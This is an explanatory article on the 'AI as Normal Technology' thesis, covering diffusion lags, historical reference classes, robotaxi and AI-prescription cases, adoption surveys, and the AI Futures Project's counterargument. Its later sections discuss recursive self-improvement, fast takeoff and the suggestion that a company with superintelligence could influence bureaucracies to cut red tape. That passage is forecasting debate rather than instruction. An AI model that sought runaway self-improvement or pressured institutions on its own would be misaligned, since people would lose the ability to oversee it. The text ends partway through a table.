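# Diffusion lag and "AI as Normal Technology" in AI forecasting

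## Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence will take several decades to change the economy, roughly as long as electricity, computers and the internet did. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the earlier book *AI Snake Oil*, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They expect AI models to keep improving, perhaps quickly, but AI affects the economy only through products, habits, organisations and laws, which change more slowly.

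Forecasters have treated the essay as an argument about reference classes, the sets of past cases whose outcomes they use to predict a new case. Someone who groups AI with electricity and the computer will expect a long diffusion lag, the time between a technology's invention and its wide, productive use.

Two weeks before the essay, a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass human abilities within a few years. Commentators have paired the two texts since, but the timing was a coincidence. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up that answers common misreadings, that the essay's date was set by the institute's symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. The two groups disagree most sharply about takeoff, the period in which AI goes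 from roughly human-level to far beyond it. AI 2027 predicts a fast takeoff, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. They also doubt that "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea.

### What "normal" means

Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal." Narayanan and Kapoor count even technologies that remade whole societies as normal, and they compare AI to electricity in the essay's second sentence. They see AI, like electricity and the internet, as a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across most of the economy. In their guide to the essay, they concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, except that it would have hidden their opposition to people who treat AI as something like a new species.

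Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that present AI is a tool under human control. The prediction is that it will remain a tool under human control for the foreseeable future and that its large economic effects will take decades. The prescription is that governments should treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies, and should prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over drastic restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a reader can accept the economic prediction without their views on safety, because the arguments for each overlap very little.

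Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are hard to separate from their prescriptions. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to AI systems. If some of the slowness they expect comes from regulators and firms choosing to keep those limits, then they are partly forecasting political choices, and a government that wanted faster adoption could prove them wrong by loosening the limits. They also call their picture the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, which makes it difficult to score.

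### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument centres on a causal chain from invention to innovation, adoption and diffusion. They use "invention" to mean developing new AI methods and capabilities, such as a new language model, and "innovation" to mean building products and applications from those methods. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the social process by which adoption grows, including changes to organisations, laws and norms.

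Deployment means making a capability available to users, whether or not they use it. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who talk about rapid adoption often confuse deployment with diffusion. As an example, Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly in an interview that about a year after OpenAI first released its "reasoning" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used them on a given day.

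In slides for a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gave an example, a measure and speed limits for each stage. The table follows the slides but uses the essay's names for the stages (the slides split diffusion into "early adoption" and "adaptation").

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers herding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
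| Innovation | An AI code editor | The gap between capability and reliability | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps professionals |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves, safety | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends least on the limits on invention. They suspect that AI research concentrates on established ideas, and they cite an analysis of over a billion citations in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas are least likely to catch on in the fields that publish most. But they say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so their case has to rest on the stages after invention.

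### Safety testing

In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for instance by predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most of these applications use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. None use transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the lag largely to safety, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee in testing every condition it will meet in use. Regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, reinforces this limit on adoption. The two predict that diffusion will generally remain slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

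Their main illustration is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but one of the variables Epic trained it on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. When doctors prescribe antibiotics, they often already suspect sepsis, so the variable depended on the outcome the tool was meant to predict, and it inflated the test results. The tool performed much worse in hospitals. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a medical review, reports that in an outside test the tool caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

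This is good evidence that internal testing can fail badly, but it supports slow diffusion less well than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They blame the failure on errors that are hard to catch in complex models, but Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the original tool as a penalised logistic regression, which is closely related to the simple techniques that Narayanan and Kapoor say cautious institutions prefer. Hospitals were not slow to adopt the tool either. Hundreds installed it after its release in 2018, and health systems commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients.

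The lag came afterwards. In 2022 Epic released a second, more complex model, which beat the first at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues compared them. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still ran the original, while 95 ran the replacement. Even the new version is hard to work with, because when it was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the site. The sepsis tool therefore fits a looser form of the thesis, in which *productive* use takes a long time. It gives little support to the idea that concern for safety reliably holds back adoption.

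### Factories, habits and institutions

Outside the high-stakes fields, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can spread only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. Their main example is the electrification of factories, as described by the economic historian Paul David. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared the computer with the dynamo to explain why economists around 1990 saw rapid innovation but disappointing growth in measured productivity.

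Narayanan and Kapoor, following David, count nearly 40 years between Edison's first central generating station and clear gains in the productivity statistics. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's account of David's history. A steam-powered factory ran off one huge engine, with the floors stacked around it and drive belts, all running at the same speed, carrying power to the machines. Switching such a building to electricity changed little, because the layout and the order of work stayed the same. The gains came once owners saw that electricity could power many small machines separately, and redesigned the whole factory around the production line. This required new ways of organising work and different hiring and training, since workers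 now had more autonomy, and firms could find these only by experiment.

It is unclear how far the 40 years carry over to AI. A factory building is expensive and lasts for decades, so an owner with a serviceable steam plant had good reason to wait. A firm that wants to use a language model has less to replace. The parallel is stronger for organisational change, and Narayanan gives a contemporary example. Software companies today write one large program and sell it to thousands of clients, who adapt their routines to fit it. If AI could produce such a program from a prompt, he told O'Reilly, developers would sit down with each client and generate software for that particular team, which would change what business software is. He expects this to take decades and thinks the rate of AI progress has little to do with it. The example shows what would have to change, but the estimate of decades comes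 from the historical cases.

Institutions can be even slower to adopt new technology. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They add that earlier technologies have already made the economy efficient, so AI often speeds up steps that aren't bottlenecks.

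### Learning in the real world

Product development also has a speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess to a superhuman level in hours by playing against itself, and the games it lost harmed no one. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar cycle, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving yields better data, and developers use the data to improve the software. That cycle took more than two decades because developers could expand road trials only as far as safety permitted, so each round could be only somewhat larger than the last.

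Narayanan and Kapoor see milder versions of the problem in booking travel or serving customers, where an AI agent's errors are serious enough that nobody wants it to learn by making them. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also tacit, held by staff but not written down, so a model cannot learn it from text. Developers may therefore have to repeat the learning cycle in each industry, sometimes in each firm, and privacy rules and trade secrets limit how much one firm's experience can help another. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will rightly limit how many are run.

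Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions. Language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation application, which once took specialists years. Their claim covers applications that developers cannot easily simulate and in which errors have serious consequences.

That restriction also shapes Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of benchmarks, the standard tests AI researchers use to measure progress. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam in 2023. But the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which suits a language model, and largely leaves out the practical skills lawyers use at work, which are hard to test in a standard format. Researchers can easily score how well a model sorts legal requests by area of law, because there are right answers. Preparing a filing is harder to score, because it calls for judgement and competent lawyers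 will disagree about strategy, yet this is the task whose automation would transform the profession. Narayanan and Kapoor generalise that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Forecasts have the same flaw, because forecasters need questions with unambiguous answers and so define milestones by narrow skills. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave it a 95% chance of arriving by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that passing that test would not show whether a machine can replace a single professional. This is a fair criticism of the question, but models that pass such exams may still be able to do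 professional work, and someone has to find out by using them for it.

### Why faster models would not be enough

These limits combine in what Narayanan and Kapoor call a feedback loop between innovation and diffusion. Developers discover a product's faults when people use it, and people use it more widely once developers have dealt with them. The loop ran for several decades with electricity, computers and the internet.

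If a laboratory produced a much better model every week, a hospital would still need to try each one on its own patients, staff would need to learn when to trust it, and an insurer or a court would need to settle who pays when it errs. Having the next model ready would not shorten any of these steps. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think the loop holds however fast methods improve, and why recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, plays little part in their argument. They acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

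Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively about how long one turn of the loop takes. They say much less about how many turns a product needs, which surely depends on the model. Translation software once needed a great many turns and now needs very few. A system that could learn a firm's unwritten habits by watching its staff for a week would need fewer turns than one that had to be corrected case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that tacit knowledge is local and real-world errors have serious consequences whatever the model. This is plausible for surgery and driving but less obviously true of bookkeeping, for example.

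Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason, independent of the loop, to expect gradual effects. Once a machine can do a task, the task's cost falls, and so does its value relative to human labour. People move to work that machines do not yet do, some of which may not exist today. If half of today's tasks were automated, those tasks would account for less than half of what the economy paid for a generation later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect no single moment when a large part of the economy becomes automatable. The threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly defined as a system that can perform every economically valuable task, would also keep shifting as those tasks changed.

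Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the new work to be specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, as factory workers came to supervise machines. Narayanan uses radiology to show how poorly AI's capability predicts employment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. But official projections show the occupation growing for decades. Narayanan suggests this may be because a job is more than a bundle of tasks, and he does not credit the growth to any skill at which radiologists have been shown to beat the software.

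The weak point is the assumption that people will always have other work to move to. So far, automation has left large areas of work untouched, and displaced workers have moved into them. But strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do at least as well, faster and more cheaply, could take on new tasks, including supervision, as soon as they appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that such a system would make human labour unnecessary, because they think AI will seldom do much better than people who use AI. Anyone who doubts this has little reason to find the point about falling value reassuring.

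### Robotaxis and acne prescriptions in late 2026

Self-driving cars, the essay's own example, have advanced since April 2025. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and by its own count gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found that its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*).

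On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and a pause, and Waymo had brought freeway rides back only gradually from late July. After the November order, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market.

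Much of this is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. A regulator took away part of the service because of unusual situations that arise only on real roads, even though the average record was favourable. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand, a standard that better software can meet only slowly. Reimer also pointed out that remote staff still help cars that run into trouble.

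But the ban covers only freeways, and Waymo still provides half a million rides a week on other roads. A technology that took two decades to mature is now an ordinary commercial service in one of the most safety-critical settings. California will lift the ban when Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In this case, then, the legal limit depends on what the cars can do, and faster progress in AI methods would end it sooner.

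In a more recent case, from medicine, Utah began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review that physician oversight would come in three stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription in advance. For up to 500 patients after that, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician checks only a sample. Accounts differ on how often these later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples in the last, while the company's description, in ABC News' *Medical company announces program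 for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), has reviews at least weekly and then a 10% sample each month. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

This caution closely fits the essay's argument. The system can choose only among preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. Utah has granted a temporary exemption from particular rules, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm. Federal law still applies in full, so Utah cannot settle whether the system counts as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, a question Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised in ASCO AI in Oncology.

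The timetable is less consistent with a forecast of decades. The company gives minimum lengths of four weeks for the opening stage and eight for the next, so the system could go from full review to sampled review in about three months. Utah also has an office whose job includes negotiating such exemptions, and the state has reused the design. In a separate pilot for prescription renewals with the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review 250 requests beforehand and 1,000 afterwards, then monthly samples. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the adaptation of laws as the slowest part of diffusion, but Utah has found a way, for a low-risk treatment, to adapt its rules first and gather the evidence as it goes. Whether that shortens the lag for medicine generally will depend on whether regulators extend the method to drugs that can do serious harm, and on whether other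 states and the FDA accept it.

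## Forecasting AI from the record of past technologies

Institutions are holding back Waymo's robotaxis and allowing AI prescriptions in Utah, but cases like these don't show when AI will have spread through the whole economy. Forecasters who want a date use a reference class. They choose a set of past technologies, measure the diffusion lag of each, choose a start date for AI, and adjust the result for how AI differs from those technologies.

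Paul David found a lag of about 40 years for electric power. If AI follows the same lag, its large economic effects would arrive in 2062 counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or in 2052 counting from 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) clearly beat older methods at recognising images. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field of AI got its name, would put them in 1996, which is plainly wrong.

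The 1996 date is wrong because it counts David's 40-year lag from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, a research event, whereas David counted from the opening of Edison's generating station, a commercial service. Electricity took about 90 years from Michael Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction in 1831, and adding 90 years to the Dartmouth date gives 2046. The closest AI counterpart to Edison's station is ChatGPT, released in 2022. Adding 40 years to that date gives 2062, the forecast that follows David's measurement most closely.

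The choice of which past technologies to compare AI with matters as much as the date. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI with three inventions that raised productivity in different ways. The light bulb sped up growth only while people were installing it. The dynamo had a longer effect because it prompted firms to redesign their factories and dynamos themselves kept improving. The microscope made research more efficient, which can raise growth for as long as research continues. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. If they are right about the microscope, a forecaster who looks only at how fast firms adopt AI will miss part of its effect. They still expect the process to be slow, and cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on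 company-wide earnings.

General-purpose technologies also differ in how quickly they raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised British productivity only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. Computing raised productivity much faster, and Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, suggests that AI may do the same. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and the American productivity boom came in the late 1990s. The same interval from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end in the late 2030s.

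### How long technologies took to arrive

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. This lag ends when the technology arrives in a country, so it doesn't confirm David's 40 years, which measures something else. Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from the shape of the technology's usage curve, which climbs steeply after arrival and flattens later.

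In their 2008 draft, for example, Comin and Hobijn date steam and motor ships from an American patent of 1788 and estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Much of the 45-year average lag is therefore the time inventions took to reach countries far from where they began. Generative AI has already reached the United States, so forecasters cannot use that average to estimate how long American firms will take to use it well.

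The same research also shows that newer technologies arrive sooner after their invention. In the 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology did not start it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026) and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

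The most recent figures probably exaggerate the acceleration. For 4G, Fink and colleagues count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it, which is closer to deployment than to adoption. The data also end in 2023, so a technology launched in 2009 cannot show a 40-year lag. Some newer technologies were slow. Solar power took 56 years from the first silicon cell in 1954, and electric cars took 37 years from a 1973 prototype. AI software should spread more like the internet than like solar panels, but robots and data centres may not.

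A forecaster could use the trend to adjust the electricity example. Fink and colleagues estimate that in rich countries the lag is 0.68% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. If the lag to *productive* use shrank at the same rate, 40 years for a technology of 1882 would become about 15 years for one of 2022, which gives 2037 instead of 2062. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the two lags shrink together, but it agrees with the estimate from the personal computer. The historical record can therefore support 2037 about as well as 2062. Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" could cover either date, but a government would have about ten years to prepare for the first and 35 for the second.

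### Generative AI at work

Data on AI itself could narrow the range. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024. They found that 39.4% used generative AI, compared with 20% who used personal computers three years after the IBM PC. But most users did so lightly. From answers about how often and how long people used it, Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

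Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the second figure. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, and they suggest that generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the PC once one allows for hours of use and the price of a computer. The productivity figures come from multiplying the share of hours by 25%:

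- 0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%
- 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

The 25% figure is the median gain in task productivity from five randomised studies, not a survey measurement, and Bick and colleagues warned that results from small experiments might not hold across the economy. A 25% gain in productivity saves 20% of the time spent on a task, not 25%, because the task then takes 1/1.25, or 80%, of the original time.

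For a February 2025 revision of the paper, the researchers asked users how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. The answers implied that AI saved 5.4% of users' hours and 1.4% of all workers' hours. From this they estimated a potential productivity gain of 1.1%, above the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quote.

The survey has continued every quarter. The researchers now put use in August 2024 at 44.6%, so that is the right baseline for later figures. The table draws on two of their data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), and on the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

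| United States, ages 18 to 64 | First figure (August 2024 to early 2025) | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

These numbers give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI models improved enormously over the period, yet the share of work hours they assisted grew by only about half. If capability drove use directly, the share should have risen much more.

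However, the time saved rose by about half a percentage point a year. If all of it became output, that would be a large addition to American productivity growth, which is usually between 1% and 2% a year. But it may not, because workers who finish early don't necessarily do more. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* also cautions that the gains may not appear in official statistics until firms change how they organise work. At the end of 2025, Kishtainy called AI's contribution to productivity so far modest. The time saved also barely rose between the first and second quarters of 2026.

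However, the survey may fail to identify the heaviest users because its highest answer for time saved is "more than 4" hours a week. A programmer whose AI agents did a week's work overnight would give the same answer as a colleague who saved five hours. Although hours assisted are a good measure of a tool that people sit and use, they are a poor measure of a system that works unattended.

The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarizes newer results from the same survey and describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. Only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, against the 61% predicted from their tasks, and workers in other jobs built around sensitive records also use it far less than predicted. The sensitivity of these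 records is the kind of barrier Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Yet nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted share. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so use may deepen even if the models stop improving.

The shallowness also makes it hard for employers to eliminate a job, because workers in the same job tend to use AI for different parts of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge substantial job losses in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, where AI can do most of what the customer pays for.

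### Whether the boldest users set the pace

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues that the two focus on the wrong users, because the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needed meetings, a contract and training sessions to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It attributes this spread to AI being general and humanlike enough to fit into existing work, so that a lawyer might consult it much like a paralegal.

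Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures mix trivial and serious uses. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but many used it to transcribe notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also point again to how few ChatGPT users used OpenAI's "thinking" models on a given day.

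The example of the thinking models is weaker evidence of slow diffusion than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor report in the same guide that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. So the obstacle for most people was having to choose a model from a menu, and OpenAI removed it with a product update. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly count this as innovation rather than diffusion, but if people's habits took decades to change, an update should not have changed them so easily.

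Surveys of workers and firms partly support both sides. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Bick and colleagues saw a similar gap in 2024 and concluded, as Alexander says, that people were using AI in firms that had not officially adopted it. But they also found that 83% of workers whose employers encouraged them to use AI did so, compared with 7% of workers who reported no encouragement. Since 27% of workers had such encouragement, roughly four in five users were encouraged by their employers. AI therefore does not appear to have bypassed institutions, though some employers may only have been approving what their staff already did.

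Much of the disagreement comes from asking about different outcomes. National productivity is an average over all work, so a few bold users cannot raise it much until others follow. Others may follow quickly where a bold firm can take customers from a cautious one, as in software, and slowly where licences and liability bind everyone, as in surgery. Alexander and colleagues focus mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, whose use of AI could matter enormously while barely showing up in a survey of work hours. They note that Amazon transformed shopping even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. Their argument is strong for those three groups, but it doesn't show that the rest of the economy will adopt AI at the same speed.

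### The comparison with COVID-19

Alexander and colleagues also question reasoning from base rates, meaning how often something has happened before. They cite a column from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated its spread and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" noted that the world rarely changes fast and doubted the worst scenarios, even if they could not say why. The growthers were right, and Alexander and colleagues fear that policymakers will repeat the base-raters' mistake by dismissing AI risks as speculative.

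The example supports less than they want. Economists often describe diffusion with a logistic curve, in which the share of people who have adopted a technology at time *t* is

*Y(t) = c / (1 + e^−(a + bt))*

Here *c* is the ceiling, *b* is the speed and *a* sets the starting point. Early on, *Y* grows exponentially, as roughly *c·e^(a + bt)*. At that stage a curve with a high ceiling and a late start looks the same as one with a low ceiling and an early start, so one cannot tell from early growth where the curve will flatten. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it apparently had only 200 million a year later.

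In March 2020 the growthers had other grounds for expecting a high ceiling, since the virus had already escaped containment and trade and travel connected the world. Past pandemics were also a good reference class, and the base-raters erred by using ordinary months instead. Alexander and colleagues answer that few people saw past pandemics as the relevant class at the time, which is a fair warning that choosing a class is much easier in hindsight. For AI, the equivalent of knowing that the virus had escaped would be evidence that better models remove the barriers to diffusion.

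Narayanan and Kapoor use reference classes unevenly. They forecast diffusion from past technologies, but they say that AI risk has "no useful reference class" and that probabilities of catastrophe therefore lack a foundation. These positions are consistent, because general-purpose technologies have spread many times and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale being forecast. But they also argue that slow diffusion gives society time to deal with risks, so they use the record of past technologies to support a conclusion about AI risk after all. They also object that estimates of AI risk vary by orders of magnitude, though the average lags in Fink and colleagues' data also vary widely, from 2 years to 119.

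### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view, just as disappointment with GPT-5 should not have persuaded anyone of it, because they argue that the delay comes after invention. They go further and call the thesis "almost tautological", saying that its core is a causal framework rather than any particular impact, but a framework that fits every outcome cannot support a forecast that the delay will last decades.

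The forecast itself is easier to test. If better models do not speed up the later stages, the time from a new capability to its routine use should stay about the same from one generation of models to the next. A steady fall in that time, especially in medicine or law, would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, as would a sustained jump in national productivity in the early 2030s. The adoption figures so far support their forecast, except for the sudden rise in the use of thinking models. They also made a testable but vague prediction in 2025, when they told the AI 2027 group that the world of 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

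"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, but the paper argues that elections depend so much on chance that good human forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy. Alexander and colleagues see no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. They say an observer in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, whom the best amateur forecasters later beat.

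Contests that put the same questions to AI systems and trained teams can test this prediction. Because the prediction is mainly about teams, an AI system that beat only individuals would not refute it. If AI systems matched the teams and then stopped gaining on them, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence for a limit close to human performance. If the systems clearly outperformed the teams and continued to do so, the prediction would have failed.

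Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor would have one defence left, their argument in the guide that advances in AI also improve the people who use it. But a forecaster who mostly repeats an AI system's predictions doesn't show that people can keep up, so a proper test would also have to score people who work without AI.

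## Whether AI research could speed up without waiting for the wider economy

The diffusion lags of past technologies show how long ordinary firms and households took to use them well. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, thinks a takeoff would need only one kind of user, the companies that build AI. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and already use their latest models in their own research, so they don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to change. If the loop produced superintelligence, a company could then use it to reduce barriers to adoption in the wider economy, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

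In its reply, the AI Futures Project also treats the limits on real-world learning as temporary. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, sometimes after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The AI Futures Project concludes that the two decades reflect how much data current AI needs, and it expects future AI to learn more from each example. ChatGPT holds a few hundred million conversations a day, so a more efficient learner might get from them some of the social knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to come only from slow experiments.

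This is a good argument about learning, but learning is only part of the delay. Even a car that learned to drive in twenty hours would have to cover millions of miles before anyone could show it was safer than a human driver, because crashes are so rare. Testing is a much smaller problem inside an AI company, because researchers can try a new model on programming tasks in hours without endangering anyone.

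Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that building powerful AI, like deploying it, faces external bottlenecks that better technical design cannot remove. They also think researchers are nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that AI developers already rely heavily on AI and expect its role to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

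The AI Futures Project agrees that there is no single moment of sudden change. Its model has no jumps, but an exponential curve can be gradual at every point and still become extremely steep, so both sides can describe progress as gradual. They disagree about how much research speeds up as AI does more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about this, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

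Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, and at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, have tried to work out whether AI research could speed up without waiting for the wider economy. Neither group was responding to Narayanan and Kapoor. Forethought published its analysis a month before their essay, and Epoch published an article shortly after it disputing AI 2027 instead.

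### Forethought's model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that AI systems do all AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Only software can then improve, which they take to include algorithms, training methods, data and the tools built around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new improvement takes more work.

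They illustrate these two opposing forces with a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair will need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers will need four and a half, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair will finish in a month and a half, and later doublings will come faster still. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

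Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done. One doubling of software then requires 1/*r* doublings of cumulative research, so each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. Dividing the work by the workforce gives the change in time:

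*time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)*

The table assumes, as they do in their own illustrations, that the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Days for the next four doublings | Where the formula leads |
|---|---|---|---|
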